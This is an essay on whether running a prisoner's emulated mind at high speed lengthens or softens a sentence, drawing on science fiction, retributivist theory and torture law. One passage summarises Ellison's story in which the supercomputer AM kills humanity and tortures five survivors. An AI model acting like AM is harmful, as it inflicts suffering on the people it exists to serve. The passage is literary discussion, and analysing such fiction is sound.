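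The short story "Lena" (2021), by the pseudonymous writer qntm, is written as an encyclopaedia article about the first working scan of a human brain. Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, sat for the scan in 2031 and later lost control of it. By the time of the article, companies and researchers have been running copies of him for decades. The title refers to a photograph of a model that engineers used for years as a standard test image, much as people who work with uploads in the story use Acevedo's mind.

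Every copy starts with the same memories and wakes up pleased that the scan worked. The article presents this as a selling point, because the scan was made before anyone knew what happened to uploads, and later uploads are much less willing. It mentions "red-washing" and "blue-washing", procedures for making an upload cooperate, but doesn't explain either. Under heavy workloads, a copy develops serious mental illness within a year or two of subjective time. The longest-lived copy reached a subjective age of 145.

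Nobody in "Lena" wants to punish Acevedo, or even dislikes him. His suffering adds up because the owners can run as many copies of him as they like, each for a fairly short time. A thousand copies that each work for a year experience the same total time as one copy that works for a thousand subjective years, but no single copy experiences more than a year. Copying would therefore not achieve Roache's aim of making one person serve a thousand years.

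### Years put into a living head

The *Star Trek* episode Roache had in mind was almost certainly "Hard Time" (*Deep Space Nine*, April 1996). Miles O'Brien, who keeps a space station running, visits the planet Argratha and is convicted of espionage after asking too many questions about its technology. Hemenover's *Episode Synopsis* describes how O'Brien leaves his cell after twenty years, grey and ragged, then wakes up strapped to a bed to find that only a few hours have passed. Rinn, an Argrathi security officer, explains that her people give offenders memories of prison, modelled to fit each personality, because this is more efficient and effective than keeping real prisons.

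O'Brien tells everyone he was alone in the cell, but he remembers a cellmate, Ee'char, who taught him to draw patterns in the sand to keep calm. Near the end the guards stopped feeding them for weeks. O'Brien woke to find Ee'char with hidden food, attacked him and broke his neck. He then saw that Ee'char had divided the food into two equal shares. The guards brought meals again the next day.

At home, O'Brien sleeps on the floor and saves food in a napkin, and he hallucinates Ee'char around the station. He threatens a barman and nearly hits his young daughter, then takes a weapon from a locker and holds it to his chin. Julian Bashir, his friend and the station's doctor, talks him out of it and prescribes something to stop the hallucinations. Bashir can't remove the memories of imprisonment without wiping all the others. Jammer's Reviews' *Hard Time* calls "torture" a better word than "therapy"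 for what the Argrathi did.

It isn't clear whether the Argrathi made O'Brien live through the twenty years or only gave him memories of them. Rinn speaks of memories, but Kira, the officer who fetches O'Brien, calls it an interactive program. If he went through the twenty years moment by moment, and "a few hours" means four, his mind ran at a k of about 44,000, which no living brain could manage. If the Argrathi only wrote memories, he served no time. Yet he has forgotten that his wife is pregnant, and he needs help to get used to his own tools again. Living through twenty years might cause this, but adding memories would not, so the Argrathi would also have had to weaken his old ones.

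The difference matters most for the killing of Ee'char. If the program was interactive, O'Brien chose to attack him, even if Ee'char was never a person. If the Argrathi wrote the memory, they made up both the attack and the rage O'Brien remembers feeling. O'Brien says it makes no difference that the killing wasn't real, because he meant it, but if the Argrathi wrote the memory, they wrote that intention too. Roache had asked whether drug-induced remorse would be as good as spontaneous remorse. O'Brien's remorse may be artificial, and it is also about the wrong thing. He nearly kills himself over a death that never happened and feels no guilt about espionage, the only offence the Argrathi punished him for.

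Speed also leaves no time to correct a mistake. By the time the Argrathi notify the station, they have finished punishing O'Brien. During an ordinary twenty-year sentence, his friends could have appealed or negotiated, and winning his release after five years would have spared him fifteen.

Four months after "Hard Time", the American anthology series *The Outer Limits* broadcast "The Sentence". Dr Jack Henson has invented a virtual prison in which convicts serve a life sentence in a few hours, and he wants the government to use it nationwide. According to Apple TV's *The Sentence*, he argues that the sentence is so harsh that nobody will reoffend, and that its short duration will cut the cost of prisons. During a demonstration, something goes wrong while an innocent man is in the machine, and Henson has to go in himself to save the man's life.

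Both of Henson's arguments are about the punishment's future effects, not what prisoners deserve, and the first is a guess about psychology. O'Brien comes out of his twenty years more violent than he went in, and although he is also fictional, that seems at least as likely as Henson's guess. The episode focuses more on retribution. In the closing narration, transcribed in Headhunter's Holosuite Wiki's *The Sentence*, the narrator says that it is sometimes easy to demand retribution until one has been in the place of those who suffer it. This is an incomplete argument against the machine, since almost anyone who has been through a severe punishment will think worse of it, including people who deserved it. But Henson would at least learn how severe his sentences are, which a court would also need to know to make them proportional.

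### Captors who control time

In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a military supercomputer called AM has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it has kept alive and tortured for 109 years. There was no offence and no trial. AM hates humanity for making it able to think while leaving it nothing to do except wage war. Its victims are living people physically trapped inside the machine's caverns, although a commenter on Schulman's post cited the story as perhaps the most chilling depiction of a virtual hell. Ted, the narrator, brings about the deaths of the other four, which is the only way to free them. AM then turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that can't hurt itself, and speeds up and slows down his sense of time for its own amusement. Ted reports that it took him ten months to say the word "now".

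Saying "now" normally takes about half a second. If Ted had ten months of thoughts in that half-second, his k was about fifty million, a tenth of the setting that the police choose for Joe's copy. Nerve cells cannot work nearly that fast, but AM has altered the rest of him so thoroughly that it may have replaced them. Or AM may only be changing how long things seem to him. Ted couldn't tell, because his only clock is the sense of time that AM is tampering with. He thinks some hundreds of years have passed but admits he doesn't know.

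Brooker took inspiration for the ending of "White Christmas" from Stephen King's "The Jaunt" (1981), in which a machine teleports people across space almost instantly, but they have to be unconscious. Early on, researchers offer a condemned murderer a pardon if he will go through awake. He comes out, says that it's eternity in there, and dies. His experience differs from that of a fast emulation, which depends on a fast computer. The murderer has only his ordinary brain, which has almost no time to do anything during the trip, so his eternity would need a mind that could carry on without a brain.

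In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, characters travel into the future inside sealed fields where time stands still. Someone murders one woman by arranging for her to be left outside when the others go. She lives alone on an empty Earth for about forty years and dies there, while no time passes for her friends. Her mind is unaltered, yet her time runs faster relative to theirs than anyone's does in "White Christmas". This doesn't lengthen her ordeal, which lasts forty years by any running clock. So if speeding up a prisoner lengthens his punishment, it must do so by giving him more time to live through, not by widening the gap between his time and his jailer's.

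### Hell as public policy

In Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), many civilisations can record people's minds and run them in simulated afterlives. Some have built hells as well as heavens, because their religions had always threatened people with hell and the technology now made it possible. These societies punish their own dead for breaking their rules, and most of the sentences have no end. The supporters and opponents of the hells agree to settle the dispute with a simulated war. When the opponents start to lose, they cheat and attack the real computers running the hells.

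Prin and Chay, a couple from a species called the Pavuleans, enter their own people's hell to collect evidence against it. Prin escapes and testifies, but Chay is left behind and eventually decides that her earlier life was a delusion. She is hard to torment because she has no hope, so the demon who rules the place sends her to a simulated convent, where she grows old and comes to care about her life while much less time passes outside. He then takes her back to hell, where her new task is to release one sufferer a day by killing it permanently.

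Errun, a Pavulean politician, gives the main argument for the hells, which is that people need the threat of punishment after death to stop them behaving like animals. Defenders also resent other civilisations telling them how to run their affairs. Opponents reply that the hells are torture on an enormous scale, and that no decent society would keep one for any purpose.

Errun's argument rests on deterrence, which depends on what the living believe. An empty hell would frighten them just as much if everybody believed in it, so his argument supports a convincing lie at least as well as it supports a real hell. A retributivist couldn't accept the lie, because it would leave the guilty unpunished, but would also have trouble justifying endless sentences. Chay's story raises a practical difficulty with punishing by sheer length. Misery can wear out the capacity to be hurt, so her captor has to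 interrupt it with decades of ordinary life, and the officers who speed up Joe's copy have planned no such breaks.

### What a story can show

A story can show that a case is conceivable, at least in the sense that an audience can follow it without noticing a contradiction. "White Christmas" does this well. When Matt tells Joe about Greta's copy, Joe is disgusted and says that torturing a copy is no different from torturing a human being. Matt finds his certainty unusual. The Joe who says this turns out to be a copy himself. Viewers have spent an hour taking him for a man, and the discovery changes only what they know about him. Reactor describes Greta's copy as a sentient person in what is effectively slavery.

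A human actor plays the copy, so the audience sees a face in pain and hears a scream. That a program in an egg-shaped box would feel what the face expresses is a premise of the script. Viewers can also follow a story whose details don't fit together, and few will have worked out that Matt and the copy couldn't have talked at that speed. None of these works is evidence that anyone could build a cookie, or that the cookie would be conscious.

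Reviewers of these stories consistently call the prisoners' treatment torture or slavery, and one at Doux Reviews felt "horrible" for Joe even though he is a killer. These are a handful of critics who chose to write about television, but their reaction is unlikely to surprise many readers.

A viewer who recoils from all these stories may have no objection to a long sped-up sentence in itself. None of them contains the prisoner Roache asked about, a guilty murderer whom a court sentences to a very long term under humane conditions. O'Brien, the man in Henson's machine, Greta's copy and Acevedo are all innocent, and Ted is just one of the last people left to hate. Joe is guilty, but the officers choose his copy's punishment on a whim and make it as cruel as they can. The murderer in "The Jaunt" is a volunteer. Most of the victims are also alone for much of the time, starving, or in physical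 pain, any of which would be horrifying at ordinary speed.

Even if audiences were reacting to the speed itself, their reaction might be mistaken. They may only be shocked because a thousand years passing in a minute is so unfamiliar. The reaction could also be right for reasons that the stories leave out. A fairer test would compare two versions of one story in which the same guilty prisoner serves the same number of years in the same decent prison, and the only difference is how much time passes outside.

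Roache's reply to her critics is only partly convincing. Ellison and Brooker do show that a person can imagine such punishments without approving of them. But in their stories a mad computer and callous policemen inflict the punishments, so nobody who finishes either story could think the writer was recommending them, as some readers of Roache's first post thought she was.

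## Whether a sped-up sentence counts as a long one

Suppose a court sentences a thirty-year-old man to thirty years in prison, and he serves them as an emulation running at k = 1,000, in a humane simulated prison that runs at the same speed. He finishes after eleven days, and the state returns him to his own body, which has been lying unconscious. Suppose also that the emulation is conscious and that the man who wakes up is the man who committed the crime. Under an ordinary sentence, he would have lost thirty years of liberty by the clock, experienced thirty years of confinement, and missed thirty years of life outside. Under the sped-up sentence, he still experiences thirty years of confinement, but he loses only eleven days of liberty by the clock and misses only eleven days of life outside.

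| | Ordinary sentence of 30 years | 30 years at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty lost by the clock | 30 years | 11 days |
| Confinement experienced | 30 years | 30 years |
| Life outside missed | 30 years | 11 days |
| Age of his body on release | 60 | 30 |
| Free years left, if he dies at 80 | 20 | almost 50 |

A prisoner who serves thirty years in the ordinary way loses his youth and most of his working life. His parents will probably be dead when he gets out, and a daughter who was five when he went in will be thirty-five. A sped-up prisoner misses less of life outside than someone who spends two weeks in hospital, so he comes home still young, to a daughter who is still five, and he may still have his job.

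The calendar does not show how the sentence has changed him, however, or how isolated he was. He has gone thirty years without his daughter and has had that long to forget how to do his job. He may have stopped missing his wife decades ago, when she has missed him for only eleven days. He was also more cut off than most ordinary prisoners. If she wrote every day, he got a letter every two years and nine months of his time, and a one-hour visit would have taken up six weeks of his sentence.

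### Experience or liberty

The thirty years clearly count if the severity of a punishment depends on what the prisoner goes through. In *The Subjective Experience of Punishment* (2009), the law professor Adam Kolber argued that it does. He imagines two offenders, Sensitive and Insensitive, who commit the same crime and spend four years in identical prisons. Sensitive lives in constant fear and distress, while Insensitive finds prison difficult and unpleasant. Kolber thinks Sensitive's punishment is more severe, even though their sentences are the same. He compares their sentences to "truncation", an invented punishment in which a blade flies at the offender exactly six feet above the ground, decapitating very tall people and passing harmlessly over short ones.

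Kolber's main argument is that nobody should knowingly cause serious distress without a good reason, and that the reason has to cover all of the distress. A theory that considers only the liberty an offender loses can't justify the misery the state also causes him. Kolber thinks retributivists are wrong to believe that equal terms give sensitive and less sensitive offenders what they deserve. He does not conclude that sensitive offenders should get shorter terms, and he allows that there may be good policy reasons for equal ones. If a government claimed that it had locked a man up for only eleven days, Kolber's argument would still require it to justify whatever he went through in the thirty years he experienced.

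Several legal theorists have defended retributivism against the subjective view of punishment. Simons (2009) makes this case in *Retributivists Need Not and Should Not Endorse the Subjectivist Account of Punishment*. Gray (2010) argues in *Punishment as Suffering* against Kolber's claim that the unpleasant experience is "largely or entirely the punishment itself". In *Bentham on Stilts*, Markel and Flanders (2010) accept that people react differently to the same punishment, but deny that these differences matter much to how a liberal democracy should design or justify retributive punishment. After other scholars defended the subjective view, Markel, Flanders and Gray (2011) wrote in *Beyond Experience* that they remained unpersuaded.

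These critics can count the sped-up sentence as thirty years rather than eleven days, because how much time a prisoner lives through is separate from how he feels about it. Two emulations could each serve thirty years at the same k, one in despair and the other contentedly reading. An objective measure would treat them alike, but it could still count thirty years for each, since each has gone that long without being able to leave or choose his company. Kolber and his critics disagree about whether the first prisoner's despair makes his punishment more severe, but both can measure its length by the time he lives through.

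The loss of some liberties depends on calendar time. In *The Metric of Punishment Severity*, the legal philosopher Douglas Husak quotes John Rawls's definition of punishment, under which the law deprives someone of some of the normal rights of a citizen. If a man is away for eleven days that last thirty years for him, he loses his vote only if there is an election in those eleven days, but he goes without freedom of movement for all thirty years. An objective measure would have to consider each right separately.

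Theorists have proposed scales for ordinary punishments on the assumption that everybody lives at the same speed. Husak describes a scheme by Paul Robinson in which one "sanction unit" equals two weeks in prison or 160 hours of community service. The sped-up sentence is less than one unit by the clock but about 780 in the prisoner's own time. Andrew von Hirsch wanted to rank punishments by how they typically affect things like freedom of movement and earning ability. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the sped-up prisoner keeps almost all his earning years but loses thirty years of free movement.

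A court could convert experienced time into calendar time. Husak recommends day fines, in which the seriousness of the crime sets the number of units and the offender's income sets how much he pays for each. A judge could likewise set the number of experienced years according to the crime, then use k to calculate the number of calendar days. Fast and slow prisoners would then experience the same length of confinement, but slow prisoners would still miss far more of the life outside.

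### No single measure

Husak, a retributivist, looked for a unit that would measure punishments as calories measure food, and concluded that there may not be one. Some of his examples favour a subjective measure. If the state secretly places a woman under house arrest for life, but she loves staying at home and never tries the door, her punishment hardly seems severe. A seven-foot man suffers more in a six-foot cell than a five-foot man does. But a prisoner who sleeps through much of his sentence doesn't seem to have lost any less than one who lies awake, even though he feels less distress.

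Even a good measure of what the prisoner loses would cover only one of the two parts of punishment as Husak defines it. The other is censure, the official condemnation of what the offender did, which usually brings stigma. If Peter loses a lot but feels little stigma, and Paul loses little but feels a lot of stigma, Husak knows of no common scale for judging which of them the state has punished more. He would give desert a smaller part in the theory of punishment, but he doesn't want to abandon proportionality.

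Some sentences can be compared without a common scale, because one is more severe than another if it is at least as bad on every measure and worse on some. Thirty ordinary years and thirty sped-up years involve the same amount of experienced confinement, but the ordinary sentence takes away far more calendar time at liberty and far more of the prisoner's life outside. The sped-up prisoner is more isolated, but the state could reduce that by slowing him down for visits. Apart from this isolation, the ordinary sentence is harsher, so speeding up a sentence of a given experienced length makes it milder.

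Speed could make punishment harsher only if the state also added years, as in Roache's thousand-year example, and in that case the measures conflict. At k = 1,000, a thousand-year sentence takes one year by the clock. Compared with thirty ordinary years, it involves 33 times as much experienced confinement but takes away a thirtieth as much life outside and liberty by the clock. Anyone who thinks the thousand-year sentence is obviously heavier has decided that experienced confinement matters most. That is a reasonable view, but Kolber shows only that experience has to count for something.

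### Getting used to prison

If severity depends on distress, doubling the length of a sentence doubles its severity only if the prisoner is as unhappy in the second half as in the first. Kolber notes that long-term prisoners may gradually return to their usual mood. He also quotes a 1980 review of research on long confinement, which found that some prisoners deteriorated, some functioned better than before and some showed no appreciable change.

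In *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, published in Practical Ethics, Luke Davies predicted that prisoners facing several natural lifetimes in prison would no longer find life worth living, and that many more would try to kill themselves. Sandberg replied in the comments that this was largely an empirical question and that the answer might vary from person to person. He thought people generally adapt better than we expect and find hope "even in minor things", though he also called hopelessness a killer. Davies said he would happily change his mind if the evidence went against him.

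Adaptation could make an enormous difference over centuries. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a prisoner's first year causes one unit of distress and that each later year causes half as much as the year before. The total can never exceed two units, so a thousand years would be practically no worse than thirty. Now suppose that a tenth of a unit remains every year, however long he has been inside, and only the other nine-tenths fade by half each year. Then:

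*total distress after n years = 0.1n + 1.8 × (1 − 0.5^n)*

Thirty years would cause 4.8 units and a thousand years 101.8, about 21 times as much. This result depends almost entirely on the small part that never fades. Nobody has been in prison for centuries, so we cannot learn from research on prisoners how large that part would be by then, and it might even grow.

On an objective measure, adapting to prison doesn't make a long sentence milder, because a prisoner who no longer minds being locked in is still locked in. A subjectivist could also point out that adapting makes release harder. After thirty years, the man in the example may be used to prison and to very little else, and he has to go back to an employer and a family who expect the person who left eleven days ago.

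### Tomlin's argument for quick punishment

Retributivists may have their own reason to want punishment over quickly. Tomlin (2014), in *Time and Retribution*, who says he is not a committed retributivist, starts from a simple formula:

*P = S × t*

The total quantity of punishment depends on how long it lasts and how harsh it is while it lasts, so a long, mild punishment can add up to as much as a short, harsh one. Tomlin's example is a man called Glenn, for whom a ten-year ban from playing bowls might equal a month in prison. Tomlin argues that retributivists should prefer the shorter, harsher punishment, even if the two are equal in total, because they think it is bad when guilty people go unpunished.

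Tomlin compares three people who commit the same crime. Andrew is punished immediately, Barbara is punished fifty years later, and Charlotte lives for fifty years and dies unpunished. He offers three accounts of what is bad about such delays and escapes, and they have different implications for a sped-up sentence.

On the first account, the Brute Time View, an injustice lasts until the offender has received his whole punishment, and it gets worse the longer it lasts. The state should therefore finish punishing him as soon as possible. If the ordinary clock measures how long the injustice lasts, acceleration is ideal, because it ends the injustice in eleven days instead of thirty years. But Tomlin objects that this view implies Jack the Ripper's escape gets a little worse every day, for ever. He also imagines that Sleeping Beauty commits a horrific crime, sleeps for a hundred years along with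 everyone else involved, and receives her punishment on waking. It is hard to see why the hundred years should make things worse.

The Existing Bad Person View avoids these problems by counting only the time during which a living, thinking, experiencing person still has punishment to come. Speeding up a sentence may then have no advantage. If Sleeping Beauty's century doesn't count because she experiences none of it, the thirty years that a sped-up prisoner experiences presumably do. A retributivist could answer that what matters is how long society has an unpunished criminal in its midst, which is only eleven days. On a weaker version of the view, punishment only has to begin promptly. Tomlin rejects this version because a court could satisfy it by banning an offender from Birmingham, Alabama, for a thousand years.

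The last account, the In the End View, requires only that offenders eventually get what they deserve. Delay is still risky, because the prisoner may die first. Acceleration almost removes this risk, since hardly anyone dies in a given eleven days, and even a man of eighty could finish a thirty-year sentence in that time. Tomlin considers the objection that a prisoner who dies early has hardly got away with anything. He replies that if early death counted as punishment, a would-be murderer with terminal cancer would deserve no punishment. He also mentions the risk that an offender may change so much that he no longer deserves his full punishment. Acceleration doesn't reduce this risk, because people change through experience, and the emulation still experiences thirty years.

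An ordinary prison can deliver the same amount of punishment sooner only by treating the prisoner more harshly, but speeding up a digital prisoner avoids this. Tomlin supports his formula by saying that to experience something for longer is to experience more of it, so t must be time as the prisoner experiences it, while society's wait for justice is measured in clock time. Speeding up the prisoner therefore shortens the wait without changing S or t, and no day of his sentence is worse than an ordinary prison day. Anyone who wants justice done quickly for Tomlin's reasons should prefer a faster sentence to a harsher one, if both are available. This argument supports speeding up the thirty years the offender deserves, but it gives no reason to add to them.

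Tomlin also assumes that everything else is equal, but it would not be if the sentence were sped up. The punishment would be over before anyone could correct a mistake, as it was for O'Brien in *Star Trek*.

### The argument from death row

Roache came to doubt that more years always make a punishment worse. In a passage reposted on the blog Afflictor, she asked whether three hundred years in prison would be more or less severe than a life sentence is now. One consideration she gave was that longer sentences are more severe than shorter ones. But in the Aeon interview, which Schulman quoted in The New Atlantis, she noted that the vast majority of people on death row in the United States appeal to have their sentences reduced to life imprisonment. This suggests they think a short time in prison followed by death is worse than a long time in prison. So if the state extended a prisoner's life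 to lengthen his sentence, it might be treating him more leniently.

Schulman called this logic convoluted. He didn't see how a long prison sentence could be more lenient than a shorter one just because execution is worse than prison. His objection works if both sentences end in release, but a life sentence ends in death, so the prisoner would otherwise be dead during the extra years. Owen Schaefer had made this point under Roache's first post. He wrote that most convicts fight to avoid execution even if the alternative is life in prison, and that most people serving life are not constantly trying to kill themselves. He worried that life extension might accidentally benefit the people it was meant to punish.

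Death-row appeals are weak evidence that people would prefer centuries in prison to death. A prisoner may appeal because he hopes to be free one day or fears the execution itself. Even if he would rather spend next year in prison than be dead, he might not feel the same about the three-hundredth year.

The man who serves thirty years in eleven days, unlike a lifer, will be released. His prison years replace only eleven days of freedom, rather than death. An ordinary thirty-year sentence takes those years out of a man's free life, while the sped-up one adds thirty years of prison and leaves him almost all of his free years.

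This matters if the harm of prison depends on comparison. Kolber (2013), in *Against Proportional Punishment*, says that it partly does, because to know how much confinement harms someone, we have to ask how his life would have gone without it. Sandberg wondered whether courts should measure sentences in QALYs, the quality-adjusted life years that health economists use to compare treatments. Suppose we combine these ideas and count a free year as 1 and a year in a humane prison as, say, 0.5. If the man had never been caught, he would have had fifty free years, worth 50. An ordinary sentence leaves him with thirty years at 0.5 and twenty at 1, worth 35. The sped-up sentence leaves him with thirty years at 0.5 and almost fifty at 1, worth nearly 65. On this measure, the sped-up sentence makes him better off than if he had never been caught.

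The result hardly depends on the figure of 0.5. If a prison year has any value much above zero, the sped-up sentence is a benefit, and a longer one is a bigger benefit. The sped-up sentence would do as much harm as the ordinary one only if each prison year were worth about −0.5. That would be a life not worth living, which Roache had said she would not impose. So a state that used only this measure could not punish anyone by speeding him up in a decent prison.

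Most people would surely refuse thirty extra years in prison, even if those years took only eleven days of their freedom. Perhaps they would expect prison life to be worse than nothing, but it may also be a mistake to value a life by adding up its years. A prisoner can have good reason to go on living because death would end his hopes and plans, even if no one has reason to want extra prison years added to a life. If so, the death-row argument applies to a prisoner serving life who would otherwise die, but not to one who would otherwise be released.

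### Deterring, protecting, reforming and condemning

The forward-looking aims of punishment depend less on how much the prisoner goes through. Deterrence depends on what people expect, so a sped-up sentence deters would-be offenders only if they think of it as thirty years. They would see convicts come home within a fortnight looking no older, which may frighten them less than seeing people imprisoned until they are sixty. But the thought of a thousand years in prison might terrify them. Practical Ethics mentioned stronger deterrence as a possible use of longer lives, but nobody knows how people would respond to a sentence that is long for the prisoner and short for everyone else.

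If speeding people up became cheap, deterrence could also lead to abuse. Kolber points out that someone who judges punishment purely by its results might sometimes accept an extremely long sentence for a fairly minor offence, because it could prevent a great deal of crime. Such sentences are now expensive, and acceleration might save the taxpayer most of that cost. But the prisoner would suffer just as much, and anyone who judges punishment by its results has to count that suffering too.

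Speeding up a sentence does not protect the public. An ordinary thirty-year sentence keeps a dangerous man away for thirty years, while the sped-up version keeps him away for eleven days. On Roache's original timetable, he could be released the same day. Tomlin notes that young people commit most crime, which makes the comparison worse, because a man sentenced at thirty would leave an ordinary prison at sixty but would finish the sped-up sentence with the body of a thirty-year-old. He may be as cautious as a man of sixty, but the state would be relying on that. The state could keep him in a simulated world for longer, as Roache suggested, but then the public would be protected by the extra confinement and not by the speed.

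In his comments on longer lives, Sandberg thought that fixed sentences would become harder to justify as a way of protecting the public. If the aim is to keep dangerous people away, he asked, why not always lock them up for life? Retributivists would have to revise existing sentences to keep them proportional, because some very long sentences are in effect life sentences, and prisoners who lived long enough to serve every year would be punished more heavily than the judge intended.

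Sandberg expected longer lives to make little difference to people who believe in rehabilitation, although centuries of good influence might reform a few very hard cases. Acceleration offers supporters of rehabilitation more, because it could fit years of treatment into a few days and get the prisoner home before he lost his family or his job. But rehabilitation gives no reason to hold him after the treatment has worked. It is also unclear whether treatment in a sealed, fast prison would prepare him to live among people he has not seen for what feels to him like decades. A commenter on Practical Ethics noted that prison is often thought to make people more likely to reoffend. If that is true, a prisoner who experiences thirty years of prison in eleven days might be more dangerous when he leaves than when he arrived.

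Public condemnation depends on what a sentence means to other people. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Husak quotes, thought that society's disapproval, rather than the offender's pain, should fit the crime. If a victim's family sees the killer in the street eleven days after a judge sentenced him to thirty years, they may feel that the state has hardly condemned him. They might see it differently once they were used to sped-up sentences. Husak notes that the state has only limited control over stigma, which depends on social conventions. Community service, for example, may be a poor way to condemn anyone because people usually admire those who do it.

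Tomlin describes two views of how prison and condemnation are related. On the usual view, prison expresses the condemnation, though the first month may express more of it than the fiftieth. The sped-up prisoner would then receive all of the condemnation, while everyone else would see eleven days of it. On the other view, the judge condemns the offender when passing sentence, and prison only shows that the state meant it. Serving the full sentence as an emulation might show that just as well, provided the public believed that he had lived through the thirty years.

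Stigma could also make the sped-up sentence harsher. An ordinary prisoner returns after thirty years to a town where many people have forgotten the crime or moved away, but a sped-up prisoner returns while the crime is still in the news, to neighbours who think he has got off lightly. Husak argues that when an offender suffers more stigma than he deserves, the state has a reason to reduce the rest of his punishment. A judge who followed this advice might have to shorten a sped-up sentence to make up for the added stigma.

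## Whether it would be torture

Extra years in a decent digital prison may not harm a prisoner who would not otherwise have had them. A state that wants to be sure of harming him has to make those years unpleasant, and the worse they are, the more the punishment looks like torture. Owen Schaefer raised this dilemma in the first comment on Roache's original post. He thought uploading was more plausible as a punishment than life extension because whoever ran the program could make the added years not worth living, which he believed was necessary for them to count as a harm. But causing such distress on purpose would be psychological torture, which liberal states generally reject. If a crime were horrendous enough to justify torture, the state could use isolation and beatings, which are available now and probably cost much less.

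Roache admitted that she hadn't examined where severe punishment ends and torture begins. She suggested that what is humane may differ between people with ordinary lifespans and people who expect to live for centuries. She avoids the charge of torture because she also refused to make a prisoner's life not worth living. But on Schaefer's view, that means the years she would add would benefit the prisoner.

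She could have questioned his view of harm instead, since confinement takes something from a prisoner even if he is glad to be alive. Schaefer only said that he *thought* a harm had to be worse than nothing. Years can also be not worth living without being torture. Someone who is bored and lonely for decades may wish he were dead even though nobody is tormenting him. So the dilemma is weaker than it looks, though it still applies to anyone who measures punishment purely by how bad the prisoner's life is.

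### Wallace and the whip

David Wallace pointed out that whips, racks and starvation diets are "well-developed and mature technologies" that Britain chooses not to use. He argued that this is because people there think it wrong for the state to inflict so much suffering on anyone, including those who have inflicted as much themselves. They have therefore already rejected the idea that a punishment should match what the victim suffered. Retribution still calls for a severe penalty, but thirty years without liberty is severe by any standard. Roache replied that she would drop any of her techniques that proved inhumane.

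Wallace infers too quickly what the state thinks criminals deserve from what it refuses to do to them. Suppose a man owes me £100 and the law lets me collect only £50. I can obey the law and still believe he owes me the rest, and if a lawful way of collecting another £10 turns up, I have a reason to use it. A retributivist can think the same way about a murderer who deserves more punishment than any humane prison can give him.

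Whether the state may lawfully punish him by speeding him up depends on what the ban on whipping is for. If the ban limits the total suffering a state may cause, adding centuries in prison breaks it as surely as whipping does. More time in a decent prison might be acceptable if the ban instead limits the kind of thing a state may do to people. European human rights law seems closer to the second view. humanrights.is' *Corporal Punishment* describes a case brought by a teenager called Tyrer after policemen on the Isle of Man birched him on a court's orders. The birch raised his skin without cutting it, and he was sore for about a week and a half. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1978 that this was degrading punishment, yet it lets states imprison people for thirty years, which almost anyone would find worse than a birching.

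### Alone with one's thoughts

Luke Davies, writing on Practical Ethics, argued that some of the proposals were the wrong kind of punishment, chiefly the pill that would make a sentence seem longer. If it sped up a prisoner's thinking, nothing outside him could keep up, and he would be shut in with his own thoughts until the pill wore off. Davies found it hard to see how this could not be psychological torture. He assumed that the prisoner's body would stay slow. Davies said that if the prisoner could act as fast as he thought, the state would be enhancing him rather than punishing him.

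If such a pill turned thirty years into a thousand, a warder's three-second remark would last a minute and forty seconds for the prisoner, and he would have to wait for his legs to move whenever he crossed the cell. Davies is right about a drug like that, but his argument doesn't apply to an emulation in a prison that runs at the same speed as the emulation, or to a drug that only changes how long the days seem.

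Davies objected to uploading for a different reason. A thousand years of simulated hard labour couldn't injure a body, but he believed it would do psychological damage severe enough to justify a ban. He offered no evidence, and the state could hardly collect any in advance, because it would have to put a mind through the thousand years to learn what they do. Testing a copy first would do the same damage to the copy.

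The nearest evidence comes from prisoners in solitary confinement. The psychologist Craig Haney interviewed 100 randomly chosen men in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay, a Californian prison, and reported in 2003 that nearly all suffered from anxiety and about 70 per cent felt close to a breakdown. He had no comparison group in the same prison, and prisons often isolate people who are already disturbed, so the interviews can't show how much of the men's distress came from isolation. In Colorado, Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed about 250 men for a year and compared those in segregation with others in ordinary and psychiatric prisons. In their 2010 report, the segregated men generally did not deteriorate more than the rest, and many improved at first. Critics objected that the study relied heavily on questionnaires and that men moved between conditions during it.

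These prisoners could at least hear doors and see the staff who brought their meals. A mind with no input would be closer to the students whom psychologists at McGill University in Montreal paid, in the 1950s, to lie on a bed in translucent goggles and padded cuffs. Most gave up within a few days, and many saw things that weren't there. But they were free to stop, so the experiment is a poor guide to what happens to people who can't. The studies give good reason to fear for an emulation left alone for centuries, though the longest-isolated prisoners have served only decades. They provide very little evidence about an emulation that has company and something to do.

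### Whether "inhumane" marks a line

Davies admitted he had no principle for telling severe punishment from torture. Sandberg, replying in the comments, doubted there was one. He wondered whether calling something "grossly inhumane" was more than a judgement based on current cultural standards. He didn't see why a retributivist, faced with the worst crimes, should accept that the right to one's body is more basic than the right to freedom, so that a state may imprison a man but not cut him open. He suspected that the objection to cutting rested on human dignity, which is hard to apply consistently. Removing a bullet from someone under local anaesthetic because it is evidence doesn't seem to degrade them. If it does, decades in prison should too, since they are bound to change both personality and body.

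Davies answered that a general principle can apply differently in different societies. He said that keeping a man alive for many times the normal lifespan just to imprison him is inhumane today, but the same sentence would be permissible if everybody lived that long. Sandberg agreed completely and compared this to banning an offender from the internet, which was a reasonable parole condition in the 1980s and 1990s but by 2014 restricted a person's life too much.

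Their agreement has a consequence for fast emulations that neither of them drew. A convict from a society where people live eighty years who serves a thousand subjective years has spent more than twelve lifetimes in prison, even if only an afternoon passes for everyone else. By Davies's standard that is inhumane unless free people also commonly live for thousands of subjective years. The standard gives no reason to object to thirty subjective years served at high speed, because that is well within a normal lifespan.

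Sandberg also suggested that people judge making prison worse more harshly than failing to improve it, because the first seems malicious and the second only stern. A state that speeds up an ordinary sentence in ordinary conditions does neither, but one that extends a 30-year sentence to 1,000 years because 30 years would not cause enough suffering is clearly making prison worse.

### The Convention against Torture

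The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) defines torture as the intentional infliction of severe physical or mental suffering, by an official or with an official's consent, for a purpose such as punishment, interrogation or intimidation. No emergency can justify it, so a government could not use Schaefer's hypothetical excuse that the crime was horrendous enough. States must also prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture.

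The police in "White Christmas" leave a copy screaming for over a million years, which would meet every part of this definition if a court accepted the copy as a person. A court that ordered a thousand years in a decent prison would also be acting officially and in order to punish, but the suffering might not be severe. The Convention's definition does not mention duration, so a judge would have to decide whether moderate unhappiness over a very long time can amount to severe suffering when no single day of it does.

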